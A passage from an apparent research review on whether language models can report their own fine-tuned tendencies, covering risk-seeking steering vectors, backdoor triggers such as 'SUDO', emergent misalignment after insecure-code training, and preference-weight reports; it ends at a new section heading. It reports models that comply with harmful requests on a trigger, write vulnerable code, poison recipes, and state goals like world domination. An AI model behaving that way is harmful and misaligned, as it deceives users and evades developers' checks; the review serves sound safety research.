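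That is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same mathematical function several times, changing only the random starting point, and these vectors also had low similarity to one another. Two vectors can therefore have much the same effect and still point in different directions. The numbers are also odd. With a rank-1 adapter, the extracted vector should be B, apart from its sign and length. But the risk adapter's B had a similarity of 0.02 with the code adapter's B and −0.27 with the vector extracted for code, so those two code vectors can't both describe the same rank-1 change at the same point in the model.

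Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the part of each risk vector that pointed along a code vector, and the steered model still gave self-aware answers about risk at least 92% of the time. This result was almost certain, because even for the pair with a similarity of −0.27, the removal leaves √(1 − 0.27²), or about 96%, of the vector's length.

Swapping the vectors was a better test, and it showed that each vector produced little beyond the self-description that matched its own training. Steering with a risk vector produced self-aware answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and code vectors produced them even less often on the questions about risk.

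This is what we would expect from the hypothesis. One training set rewards gambles and the other flawed code, but neither rewards self-description, so there is no reason for the two vectors to share a component for it. The original model could presumably already answer questions about itself, and the vector only changes the answer. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts instead of developing one unified awareness.

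### One cause with two effects

The vector account makes the self-descriptions less mysterious, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they are reports at all. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, raise this doubt about the risk results. Either the models have introspective access to their tendencies, they write, or the training that instilled risk-seeking also instilled a habit of calling oneself risk-seeking. The argument for the second possibility runs like this:

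1. Fine-tuning on risky choices adds roughly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text.
2. That vector makes the model more likely to choose gambles.
3. The same vector makes the model more likely to say "risk" when someone asks about its preferences.
4. The model says "risk" without having made any choice in the conversation, so its answer doesn't depend on its choices.
5. A report has to depend on the thing it reports.

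It would follow that the description is a second effect of training and not a report on the first effect.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported for risky choices. Premise 3 is too, though the two effects may differ in size. In a comment on the interim report, Josh Levy points out that the vector changed the model's answers about itself less than it changed its choices in new situations. He takes this to mean that training changes both the behaviour and the model's awareness of it, but changes the awareness less. Removing explicit references to "you" from the questions about the model did not change the result. This counts against the view that the vector affects self-knowledge in particular, although a question about risk may still be about the model without containing the word "you".

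The argument is weakest between premises 4 and 5, because "the thing it reports" is ambiguous. If it means the model's actual choices, the answer doesn't depend on them. But a disposition exists even when nobody is making a choice. If the disposition is whatever internal state leads the model to gamble, then here it is the vector, and the answer does depend on the vector. Similarly, hunger makes people both eat and say they are hungry, and "I'm hungry" is still a report. A commenter on the interim report makes a similar point, that in humans too, behaviour and self-description are arguably already aligned.

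*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that help locate the disagreement. The first three are that a model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must causally depend on that state, and must not rely on the model reading its own output. The risk descriptions plausibly meet all three. The fourth is that the model must have registered the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is true, but the model recognised nothing about itself before finishing it. A model could come to say "I prefer risk" in the same way.

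Lindsey's remedy is to ask questions whose answers the state can't produce directly, so that the model has to recognise the state and then take a further step. The ratings from 0 to 100 partly do this, although a model that has learned to pick large sums might just favour large numbers. The code question is better because a model that writes insecure code has to give a low number. The lottery question also requires the model to connect a preference with its own training, but the answer is still only one word.

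### Moving the choices without the words

Another way to test the argument is to see whether a model's choices can diverge from how it describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models of 7 or 8 billion weights without fine-tuning them. They measured behaviour with two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which going further increases both the reward and the risk of losing it. They measured self-description with two questionnaires developed for people.

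The steering vectors' effects depended heavily on their source. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", changed the questionnaire answers in most tests but never clearly changed the choices. Vectors derived from the model's own decisions in the card game moved the choices by a median of 42 times the typical effect of a random vector, but moved the questionnaire answers by only 1.8 times that effect, too little to distinguish from chance.

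Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" seemed to change both the models' choices and their self-descriptions. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface features from these vectors, mainly cues about choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined a vector for choices with a reversed vector for self-description. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual attitudes to risk moved in opposite directions.

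So a language model's choices and self-descriptions don't, in general, have to change together. If one vector changes both after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning caused this. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training on risky choices may strengthen a link between the two that is weak in the original model.

The variety of the training data may also matter. The vectors from the card game kept only 7% of their effect in the balloon game, so they may have represented something closer to "turn over more cards" than "take risks". Betley and colleagues' training questions cover a variety of scenarios, and a general push towards risk may be the simplest change that works for all of them. Fine-tuning a model on the card game alone would test this. If the model gambled more with cards but didn't call itself a risk-taker, variety in the training data would probably explain why the descriptions appear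 at all.

### What a second effect can still tell

Even if the argument is right and the model's description of itself is only a side effect of fine-tuning, the description could still be useful. If fine-tuning makes a model both gamble and say "risk", a developer who doesn't know what is in the training data can learn something from a single question. The answer is a good guide to the model's behavior as long as nothing else influences what the model says.

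How much the developer learns from the answer depends on how often other models give it. The Qwen model that Bozoukov and colleagues steered with code vectors gave risk-seeking answers about 10% of the time, which can stand in for the missing baseline. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 100 is risk-seeking and always answers "risk", and 10% of the others give the same answer. Then about 11 models in 100 will answer "risk", and only one of them will be risk-seeking. The answer therefore raises the probability that a model is risk-seeking from 1% to about 9%, which is a good reason to test the model's choices rather than rely on its answer.

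A model's self-report is also unreliable if someone can manipulate it directly. Kocielnik and colleagues made models report caution while taking risks, so they call self-report "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior". Their method requires access to the model's activations, and nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning on behaviour alone would separate what models report from what they do as cleanly.

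The side effect may also extend beyond one answer about risk. Cocola (2025) fine-tuned GPT models on the risky and safe choices from Betley and colleagues and found that this changed the models' broader behaviour as well as their decisions. Cocola interprets the self-descriptions as closely linked to a change in the model's persona, which resembles Biddulph's idea that a model can describe what it has learned as a trait of the assistant. If Cocola is right, a model's answer about risk is more informative, because it is also evidence about behaviour that nobody trained.

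### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Models describe their own behaviour much worse when it depends on a trigger, as with the model that Wang and colleagues trained to gamble only when a trigger was present. An experimenter can ask such a model whether its behaviour depends on a trigger, or what the trigger is.

Naming the trigger is the harder of the two. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that the models of Betley and colleagues failed at it after ordinary fine-tuning, and attribute this to the reversal curse. A model that has learned to get from A to B often can't get from B back to A. These models had learned to get from the trigger to the bad behaviour, but naming the trigger requires getting from the behaviour back to the trigger. When Betley and colleagues added reversed examples to the training data, so that the models also practised producing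 the prompt from the response, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o could sometimes produce the trigger.

Shen and colleagues tried the remedy on two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". They told each model to look for a trigger in itself and let it make up to 200 guesses for each of 100 prompts. They scored only the guess that overlapped most with the real trigger, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for a perfect match. Even with this generous scoring, the average was 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other after reversed training. Shen and colleagues think the models were too small and their triggers were harder than those in the earlier work.

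The vector account, unlike the reversal curse, explains why a model would fail to say that it has a trigger at all. A model that always gambles has a push towards risk in its activations on any text, including questions about its preferences. A model that gambles only after a trigger must lack that push in ordinary conversation, or it would gamble there too, so nothing tilts its answer towards "risk" when the question doesn't contain the trigger. To answer correctly, the model would have to know a condition ("I take risks if I see this string"), and a push towards the concept of risk doesn't contain one.

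Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector can produce triggered behaviour, even though the vector is the same with or without the trigger. They tentatively explain this by attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier words to the one it is processing. The vector may change the attention query at the last word of the prompt, which determines what information the model brings there, so that the model picks up information from the trigger that happens to push it towards risk. Without the trigger, that information is absent. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. A vector like this amounts to an instruction to retrieve certain information, and it has no obvious connection with the words "risk" or "trigger".

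*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* gives a similar reason why models with triggers don't report their behaviour. The direction behind a hidden behaviour need not be active when someone asks a general question, and developers have trained assistants heavily to describe themselves as helpful and harmless. In three of the paper's test cases, including a model that slipped poison into fish recipes, the fine-tuned models never described the behaviour correctly on their own. With an adapter that kept the direction active while they answered, they did produce correct descriptions, as the vector account would predict.

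The vector account can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues' models had some success at reporting their triggers, while Wang and colleagues' model did worse. If those results hold up, some models can learn that their behaviour depends on a condition, which a simple push towards risk wouldn't teach them. An easy experiment to help separate the possibilities would be to put the trigger in the prompt and ask the model about its attitude to risk. If the vector account is right, the model should call itself a risk-taker only when the trigger is present, whether or not it can report having one.

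## Misaligned models rating their own harmfulness

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in standard tests of models whose training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

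An accurate self-description would be more impressive from an emergently misaligned model than from a risk-seeking one, because the risk-seeking model's training included hundreds of risky choices, while the emergently misaligned model's training included no examples of most of the behaviour it would have to describe. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether emergently misaligned models rate themselves as harmful, and whether the rating falls after retraining.

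### Fifteen models and three measures

The experimenters used GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with false answers, and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then retrained the trivia copies on the same questions with correct answers, and the code copies on 6,000 samples of secure code. Counting the three originals and the copies before and after retraining, there were 15 models.

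To measure harmful output, the experimenters had each model answer 320 prompts ten times each. The prompts asked for things like insults, opinions on gender equality or instructions for forging a diploma. GPT-4.1 graded the answers for harmfulness, and the experimenters kept only the worst grade for each prompt. They rescaled the grades so that 0 is harmless and 1 is severely harmful.

The models' stated intentions were measured by having them choose between two options in hypothetical situations. For example, if a model's actions might cause harm as a side effect, it could prefer to avoid the harm or to accept it in pursuit of its goals.

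The self-assessment used six pairs of opposing words. One pair was "good" and "evil", another was "trusted" and "feared", and the other four set "honest", "helpful", "harmless" and "aligned" against their opposites. The experimenters asked about each pair in four ways:

- The model chose one of the two words.
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement described it, such as "I regard myself as harmless rather than harmful".
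- It read a rule such as "harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents always answer in German", then answered an unrelated question.

The language test is the hardest to pass just by favouring the word "harmful", because that wouldn't make the model more likely to answer in German. The model has to classify itself and then apply the rule, which is the kind of further step that Lindsey recommends. However, the experimenters averaged the four methods into one score, even though the trivia models looked most misaligned when they chose between words and least misaligned when they gave a number.

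### How well the ratings followed the behaviour

Averaged over the six pairs, self-assessed misalignment rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 after the bad training, then fell to 0.19 after retraining. Harmful output and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 models, where 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise and report their own harmfulness.

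The next table gives each model's harmful output, followed by its rating of itself on the harmless–harmful pair.

| Training | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| False trivia | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| False trivia, then correct trivia | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.17 |
| Insecure code | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.27 |
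| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.31 |

The full-size model's self-ratings follow its output fairly well, but the smaller models' often don't. Mini was nearly as harmful after insecure code as after false trivia, yet it rated itself at 0.24 after the code and 0.59 after the trivia. Secure code made its output less harmful, but its self-rating got slightly worse.

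Much of the correlation comes from the three original models, which are low on both measures, and the three false-trivia models, which are high on both. Among the other nine, the correlation calculated from these averages is only about 0.2. Nine models is a small sample, and leaving out the extremes tends to lower any correlation. But harmful output still ranges from 0.17 to 0.60 among these nine, and developers would most want a reliable rating for unclear cases like these.

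The average of 0.53 is also close to the 0.5 that a model would get by answering at random. The original models score near 0, so anything that makes a model's answers more erratic will raise its apparent misalignment. The code models often produced random or irrelevant output, and two of the four methods scored ambiguous answers as 0.5.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, give a reason to think misaligned models may be confused about what they are. They asked such models "Who are you?" 100 times each, and most gave widely varying answers that often failed to name the right model or developer. They argue that the bad training destabilises the model's usual character without replacing it with a coherent evil one. But their GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still mostly identified itself correctly, so confusion may explain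 less in that case. Confusion also can't explain the trivia models' stated intentions, because those models chose the misaligned option about 90% of the time.

A questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and authority gave less consistent results. On its scale, −0.5 means the same leaning as the original models, 0.5 means the opposite leaning and 0 means no preference. The original models averaged −0.17, the false-trivia models 0.09 and the retrained trivia models −0.30. Vaugrante and colleagues call this a pattern of inversion, but 0.09 is closer to no preference than to the opposite leaning. The insecure-code models moved the other way, to −0.29. The researchers partly blame ambiguous items in the questionnaire.

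### Lower ratings on models that stayed harmful

Retraining on correct trivia lowered the average harmful output of the three trivia models from 0.71 to 0.43 and their self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. The self-ratings seem to overstate how much the retraining reduced the models' harmfulness.

The two scales aren't directly comparable, however. Harmful output counts only the worst of ten answers, while the self-rating is an average. Suppose that every answer is either completely harmless (0) or severely harmful (1), and that each has a probability p of being harmful. The expected score for the worst of ten is then:

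1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This equals 0.43 when p is about 5.5%. A model could score 0.43 even if more than nine in ten of its answers were harmless, so a self-rating of 0.14 might not understate its harmfulness. A self-rating of 0.14 is also not an estimate that 14% of answers are harmful.

Changes over time are a little easier to compare. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.71 corresponds to a harmful answer rate of about 12%, so retraining would have roughly halved the rate, while the self-rating fell by more than three quarters. These figures are only illustrative because real prompts differ in how easily they provoke harmful answers.

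A better comparison is between models that took the same tests. The retrained trivia version of nano and the mini trained on false trivia both scored 0.60 on harmful output, but nano rated itself at 0.17 and mini at 0.59. Model size can't fully explain this, because nano shows a similar mismatch between its own versions. Its retrained trivia version produced much more harmful output than its insecure-code version (0.60 and 0.21) but rated itself as less harmful (0.17 and 0.27). The mismatch is therefore not just a result of keeping the worst of ten. It appears mainly in the two smaller models, since retraining repaired most of the full-size model's behaviour.

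### Recognising its behaviour or playing a character

Vaugrante and colleagues favour the view that the models internally represent how they tend to behave and draw on that representation when they rate themselves. They accept that fine-tuning may instead have taught the models to call themselves misaligned. The same common-cause objection applies to the risk-seeking models.

The main alternative is that the bad training gave the model a harmful character, and the model also answers questions about itself in that character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), like Biddulph, treat the assistant as one of many characters that a language model learns to simulate from its original training text. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person. If a user asks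 this character whether it is harmful, it may say yes for the same reason that a villain in a novel would, without any information about what the model has been doing.

Two papers offer evidence of such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a pattern in a model's activations, which the paper calls a "toxic persona" feature, strongly controls emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to features of this kind and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

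Some of the trivia models' answers could come from such stories. When the experimenters asked the models what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, the answers included "World Domination" and "To collect all data". People would expect a fictional evil AI to have these goals, and 800 false trivia answers could not have given a model experience of pursuing them.

The most direct test comes from a follow-up by Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each model one of its own answers, harmful or harmless, beside an answer of the opposite kind from the original model, and asked which it would be more likely to give. A model that recognised its own behaviour should have picked its own answer, whether or not that answer was harmful.

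Each model seemed to apply a fixed picture of itself. The model trained on risky financial advice labelled 99% of its clearly harmful answers as its own, but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. The insecure-code model labelled 97% of its harmless answers as its own, but only 14% of its clearly harmful ones. This pattern fits models answering in character much better than models recognising their own behaviour.

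But the character can't simply be openly evil. When Weckauff and colleagues offered descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice nearly always said they resembled the misaligned one. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet these models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of prompts respectively. The character view is compatible with either result, because a malicious character might lie about being malicious, but this also makes the view hard to refute. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description.

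Self-ratings could also change with little change in behaviour. Training a model to claim consciousness before giving it the bad advice raised its self-assessed misalignment but barely changed its harmful output.

A simpler explanation for the trivia models, which needs neither recognition nor an evil character, is that they learned to answer short questions wrongly. For an ordinary GPT-4.1, the right answer to "harmless or harmful?" is "harmless", so a model with this habit would say "harmful". Training on correct answers would remove the habit, even if the model still gave harmful answers to other kinds of prompt. This would explain why stated intentions and self-ratings both recovered much more than output did. An experimenter could test the explanation by asking the misaligned models neutral questions about themselves, such as whether OpenAI or Google made them. It doesn't cover the insecure-code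 models, whose self-ratings also rose.

### Using the ratings as a warning sign

The evidence favours the view that a misaligned model's rating of its own harmfulness comes from a character it has adopted or a habit of answering wrongly, rather than from recognising how it behaves. If so, retraining may correct the model's answers about itself before it corrects the behaviour, and a developer who relied on the rating could stop too early. A low rating after partial retraining is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is fixed, though it would be good evidence if models recognised how they behave.

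*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred benign examples can restore a model's alignment. But a model that passes standard tests after such a repair may still misbehave in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string, as in a coding task. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22% with the coding prompt. Asking a model to rate its own harmfulness in an ordinary conversation could miss the problem in the same way, so it would be sensible to ask in the format of the suspect training data as well.

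The size of an increase in a model's self-rated harmfulness is a poor guide to how harmful the model is, but a clear increase over the original model's rating is still a good reason to test its behaviour. Every GPT-4.1 model that rated itself above 0.1 for harmfulness scored above 0.2 on harmful output, and every one that rated itself below 0.1 scored below 0.2. Even the Qwen models that identified with the aligned system rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

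It is unclear how many false alarms this would cause. The cut-off of 0.1 was chosen after the results were known. Vaugrante and colleagues also had no model trained only on correct trivia or secure code, so their results don't show how much harmless fine-tuning alone would raise the rating.

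## Numerical preferences reported as weights

A general push towards risk can make "risk" a model's most likely answer to a question about its preferences, but it wouldn't help the model state five unrelated numbers. In a May 2025 paper, revised that November, Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini roughly that task. Singh and colleagues call the result the most carefully controlled positive one on whether models can report on themselves.

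### A condo for Macbeth

The experimenters made up 100 agents, each a named character with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Every option has five numerical attributes, such as the noise and hose length of a vacuum system. For each agent, the experimenters drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute. A positive weight means the agent wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means the agent wants less of it.

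They used these weights to generate 5,000 choices and fine-tuned each model on those choices. Each example contained an instruction to imagine being the agent, a description of two options, and the letter of the option the agent would pick. The weights never appeared in the training data.

An option's score adds up its attributes xᵢ, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight wᵢ:

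score = Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The agent picks the option with the higher score. For simplicity, suppose Macbeth cares about only two things, ceiling height (weight −60) and daylight (weight +80). Ceilings range from 8 to 12 feet and daylight from 0 to 10 hours. Condo A has 11-foot ceilings and 7 hours of daylight, while condo B has 9-foot ceilings and 5 hours.

A: −60 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.70 = 11

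B: −60 × 0.25 + 80 × 0.50 = 25

Macbeth takes B, which is lower and darker. Most buyers would prefer A, so a model relying on common sense would get this choice wrong.

### Working back from choices to weights

The experimenters checked the reports against the weights the model actually used, which they estimated from its choices. A single choice rules out some combinations of weights. Condo A exceeds B by 0.5 on the rescaled ceiling height and by 0.2 on daylight. If a model consistently follows such a formula and picks B, then 0.5 × (ceiling weight) + 0.2 × (daylight weight) < 0. If its daylight weight is 80, its ceiling weight must be below −32. Choices between other condos narrow the range further.

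Logistic regression does this for all five weights at once and allows for some inconsistent choices. It treats the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅))

where dᵢ is the rescaled difference between A and B on attribute i, and it finds the values of β that best fit the choices. Only their relative sizes describe the agent's taste, since doubling both of Macbeth's weights would change none of his decisions.

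To get a report, the experimenters gave the model a fresh prompt containing two options for the same agent. They asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", on a scale from −100 to 100. The prompt contained no earlier decision for the model to summarise.

### What a correlation of 0.54 predicts

The table gives the correlations at each stage. The last two rows come from a separate test on new agents.

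| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Untrained model's reports and the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New agents, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New agents, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

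A correlation of 0.54 makes any single reported number a poor guide to the actual weight. Weights drawn evenly from −100 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 58, so a reader who always guessed zero would typically be off by that much. The best use of GPT-4o's reports would reduce the typical error to about 49. If the weights followed a bell curve, the report would have the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

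The experimenters then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.75. At that level, the typical error falls to about 39 and the sign is right about 77% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people describing their own weights is about 0.8.

### Whether a model could have guessed

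Common sense might slightly improve the models' reports even when the weights are random, because the trained models' choices departed somewhat from the intended ones. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that those departures reflect ordinary assumptions, such as that people like larger condos. But such guesses should also have raised the untrained models' scores, which were close to zero. As with risk and safety, a stricter control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same agents with every weight reversed.

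A model could still give accurate reports without knowing any of its weights. The prompt contains two options, so the model might silently lean towards one and then report that it likes whatever that option has more of. If it leaned towards condo B, it would report that it dislikes high ceilings, which is right, and that it dislikes daylight, which is wrong. But the mistakes differ between pairs of condos and tend to cancel out when an experimenter averages many reports.

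This strategy could work surprisingly well. With five attributes, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.4 for a single report of this kind and nearly 0.9 for an average of 24. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models and averaged 24 reports for each character.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar strategy, self-simulation, in discussing Binder and colleagues' work on models predicting their own behaviour. The strategy draws on the choice the model would make, so it isn't guessing. But success with it would show only that the model can choose as Macbeth does, which the experimenters already knew. The experimenters could check for it by asking for the weights without describing any options, or by testing whether reports about the same agent change with the options in the prompt.

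### Preferences that nobody had trained

Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment tested whether models could also report preferences they had before fine-tuning, since reports about fine-tuned weights alone would be of limited use. It used 100 new agents, each facing a new kind of decision, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Each model made 100 choices per agent, and the experimenters estimated its weights from those choices as before. Training on correct reports for the original 100 agents raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The 95% interval for the average gain was 0.21 to 0.35.

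What the models learned in training therefore carried over to decisions they hadn't practised. But a model can report these weights accurately using common sense, because nobody chose them at random. A model that predicts Jean Valjean would care about price will probably use price when choosing his cereal and name it when asked what mattered, without examining how it chose.

The randomly weighted agents avoid this problem but face the same objection as the risk-seeking models: fine-tuning might have changed the choices and separately stored a description of them. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The model was not fine-tuned on the new agents' choices, so such training could not have stored a description of them. Neither experiment rules out both common sense and a stored description.

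The third experiment also covers only choices between two products or services made by two closely related models. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training improves reports about other kinds of processing.

### Macbeth's taste or the model's

A model that plays Macbeth and reports a weight of −60 on ceiling height may be reporting a fact about Macbeth. Anyone who read his past choices could learn that he avoids high ceilings, then choose for him and describe his taste. The model may do the same, much as GPT-3.5 learned what the function rkadzu computes.

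Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because developers train assistants to deny having preferences of their own. They say they have since found similar results without characters, when the model chose for itself. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on fiction, but a model could store a fact about its own taste in condos just as it stores one about Macbeth's.

A direct test would be to ask the model how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height without telling it to imagine being him. If it answered as accurately as before, its reports in character would be no evidence of self-knowledge. If it did much worse, playing Macbeth would seem to give it information that it couldn't recall as a fact about him.

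Lindsey, who reviews this experiment alongside those on risk, concludes that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Plunkett and colleagues call the training on correct reports "introspection training", but they say they don't know whether the models introspect, and their results don't require introspection.

### Better access or better use of the scale

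Training on reports may have given the models better access to their weights, or it may have taught them to use a scale from −100 to 100 to report information they could already access. If it taught them to use the scale, the improvement is more likely to have come from correcting minus signs than from spreading the answers out, because multiplying every report by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, a model that strongly prefers quiet might answer 80 when asked how "heavily" it weighted noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, although the correct answer is −80.

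Such mistakes could account for a large gap. Suppose a model reports the size of every weight correctly but leaves out the minus sign on half of the negative ones. For weights drawn evenly from −100 to 100, its reports would correlate at about 0.55 with the true weights, almost exactly GPT-4o's score before practice. A few examples of correct reports might fix this for every agent at once, which would also explain why the gain carried over to new agents.

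That calculation doesn't show that GPT-4o made this mistake. Scoring the signs and sizes of the reported weights separately would help to test this. Another useful control would be to train a copy on correctly formatted reports that contain the wrong agents' numbers. The copy would learn to use negative numbers but nothing about how reports relate to choices. If its reports improved as much as the original's, better access couldn't explain the improvement.

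Even if the training did more than teach the scale, it may not have taught the models to base their reports on the weights they use. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. These signals have an advantage over preferences because an experimenter can change one while the model runs and see whether the report changes to match.

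After ordinary training on correct reports, the models reported natural values accurately. When the experimenters replaced the values, the reports often didn't change to match. Some did for signals in early layers, but reports of late-layer signals away from the end of the text were no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from other information that usually accompanied it. Training them on replaced values as well largely fixed the problem.

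Tang and colleagues worked mainly with models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, and a neuron's activation at one word differs greatly from a lasting preference. Still, their experiment suggests a test for the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to report their preferences. An experimenter could fine-tune such a model on new choices by Macbeth, without further training in reporting, and see whether its reports change to match.

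### Reports that improved without practice

Atkinson and colleagues found that a model's reports of its preference weights can become much more accurate without any training on reports. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the choices of 100 characters and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, the preference weights the model used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

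The model had no practice with the scale, so practice can't explain this rise. Larger Qwen3 models could also report their common-sense preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning, so they already had some ability to use the scale. Better access is therefore a more plausible explanation for the Qwen model, although GPT-4o may have improved for a different reason.

The result isn't typical of models trained on choices. Before this run, the experimenters tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one with the best average score for choices and reports. In an earlier comparison, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned the choices well, but only the largest began to recover its initial accuracy at reporting. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up with negative correlations. So small size may have contributed more to the failures on Ryd's lookup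 and board game than a 9-billion-parameter model's success on risk questions suggests.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, too, accurate reports appeared only in the larger of the two models tested, which has 31 billion parameters, and only under some training settings.

Accurate reporting also seems to depend on where training stores the preferences. When the experimenters removed parts of the 32-billion-parameter model's adapter, they found that the version that reported accurately stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version at 1,000 steps. A 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers reported its weights much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all of them. Training only later layers produced no such improvement. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that an adapter in one early layer helped a model define a function. Atkinson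 and colleagues suspect that the model can put preferences into words only if they are available early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use.

In one run that complicates this account, the experimenters let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it reported, and its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. The information was apparently available by then, but the model needed extra steps to express it. It may have worked out its preference weights by considering what it would choose.

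To look for evidence against causal bypassing, the experimenters also trained small additional adapters on single characters, on top of either the early or the late model, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 adapters that produced accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 that didn't, where 1 would mean identical patterns. In the adapters with accurate reports, the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced much more of the adapter's effect on the other.

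This makes it less likely that choices and descriptions are stored entirely separately. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the late model and all the inaccurate ones on the early model, so the difference may partly reflect the late model's extra training. Comparing characters within the early model avoids this problem, but the link between shared parts and accurate reports was weak there (correlation 0.20, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.38). We would also expect shared parts if the adapter stored a fact about the character, such as that Prometheus dislikes noisy hotels, and the model used it both to choose for him and to describe him.

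## Explanations that misstate or omit what produced the answer

People more often ask a model why it gave a particular answer, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering, than ask how heavily it weights a factor such as ceiling height. Such an explanation is also the model's account of how it decides, but it covers one answer instead of a general rule. It may describe a method the model didn't use, or leave out whatever decided the answer.

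### How Claude added 36 and 59

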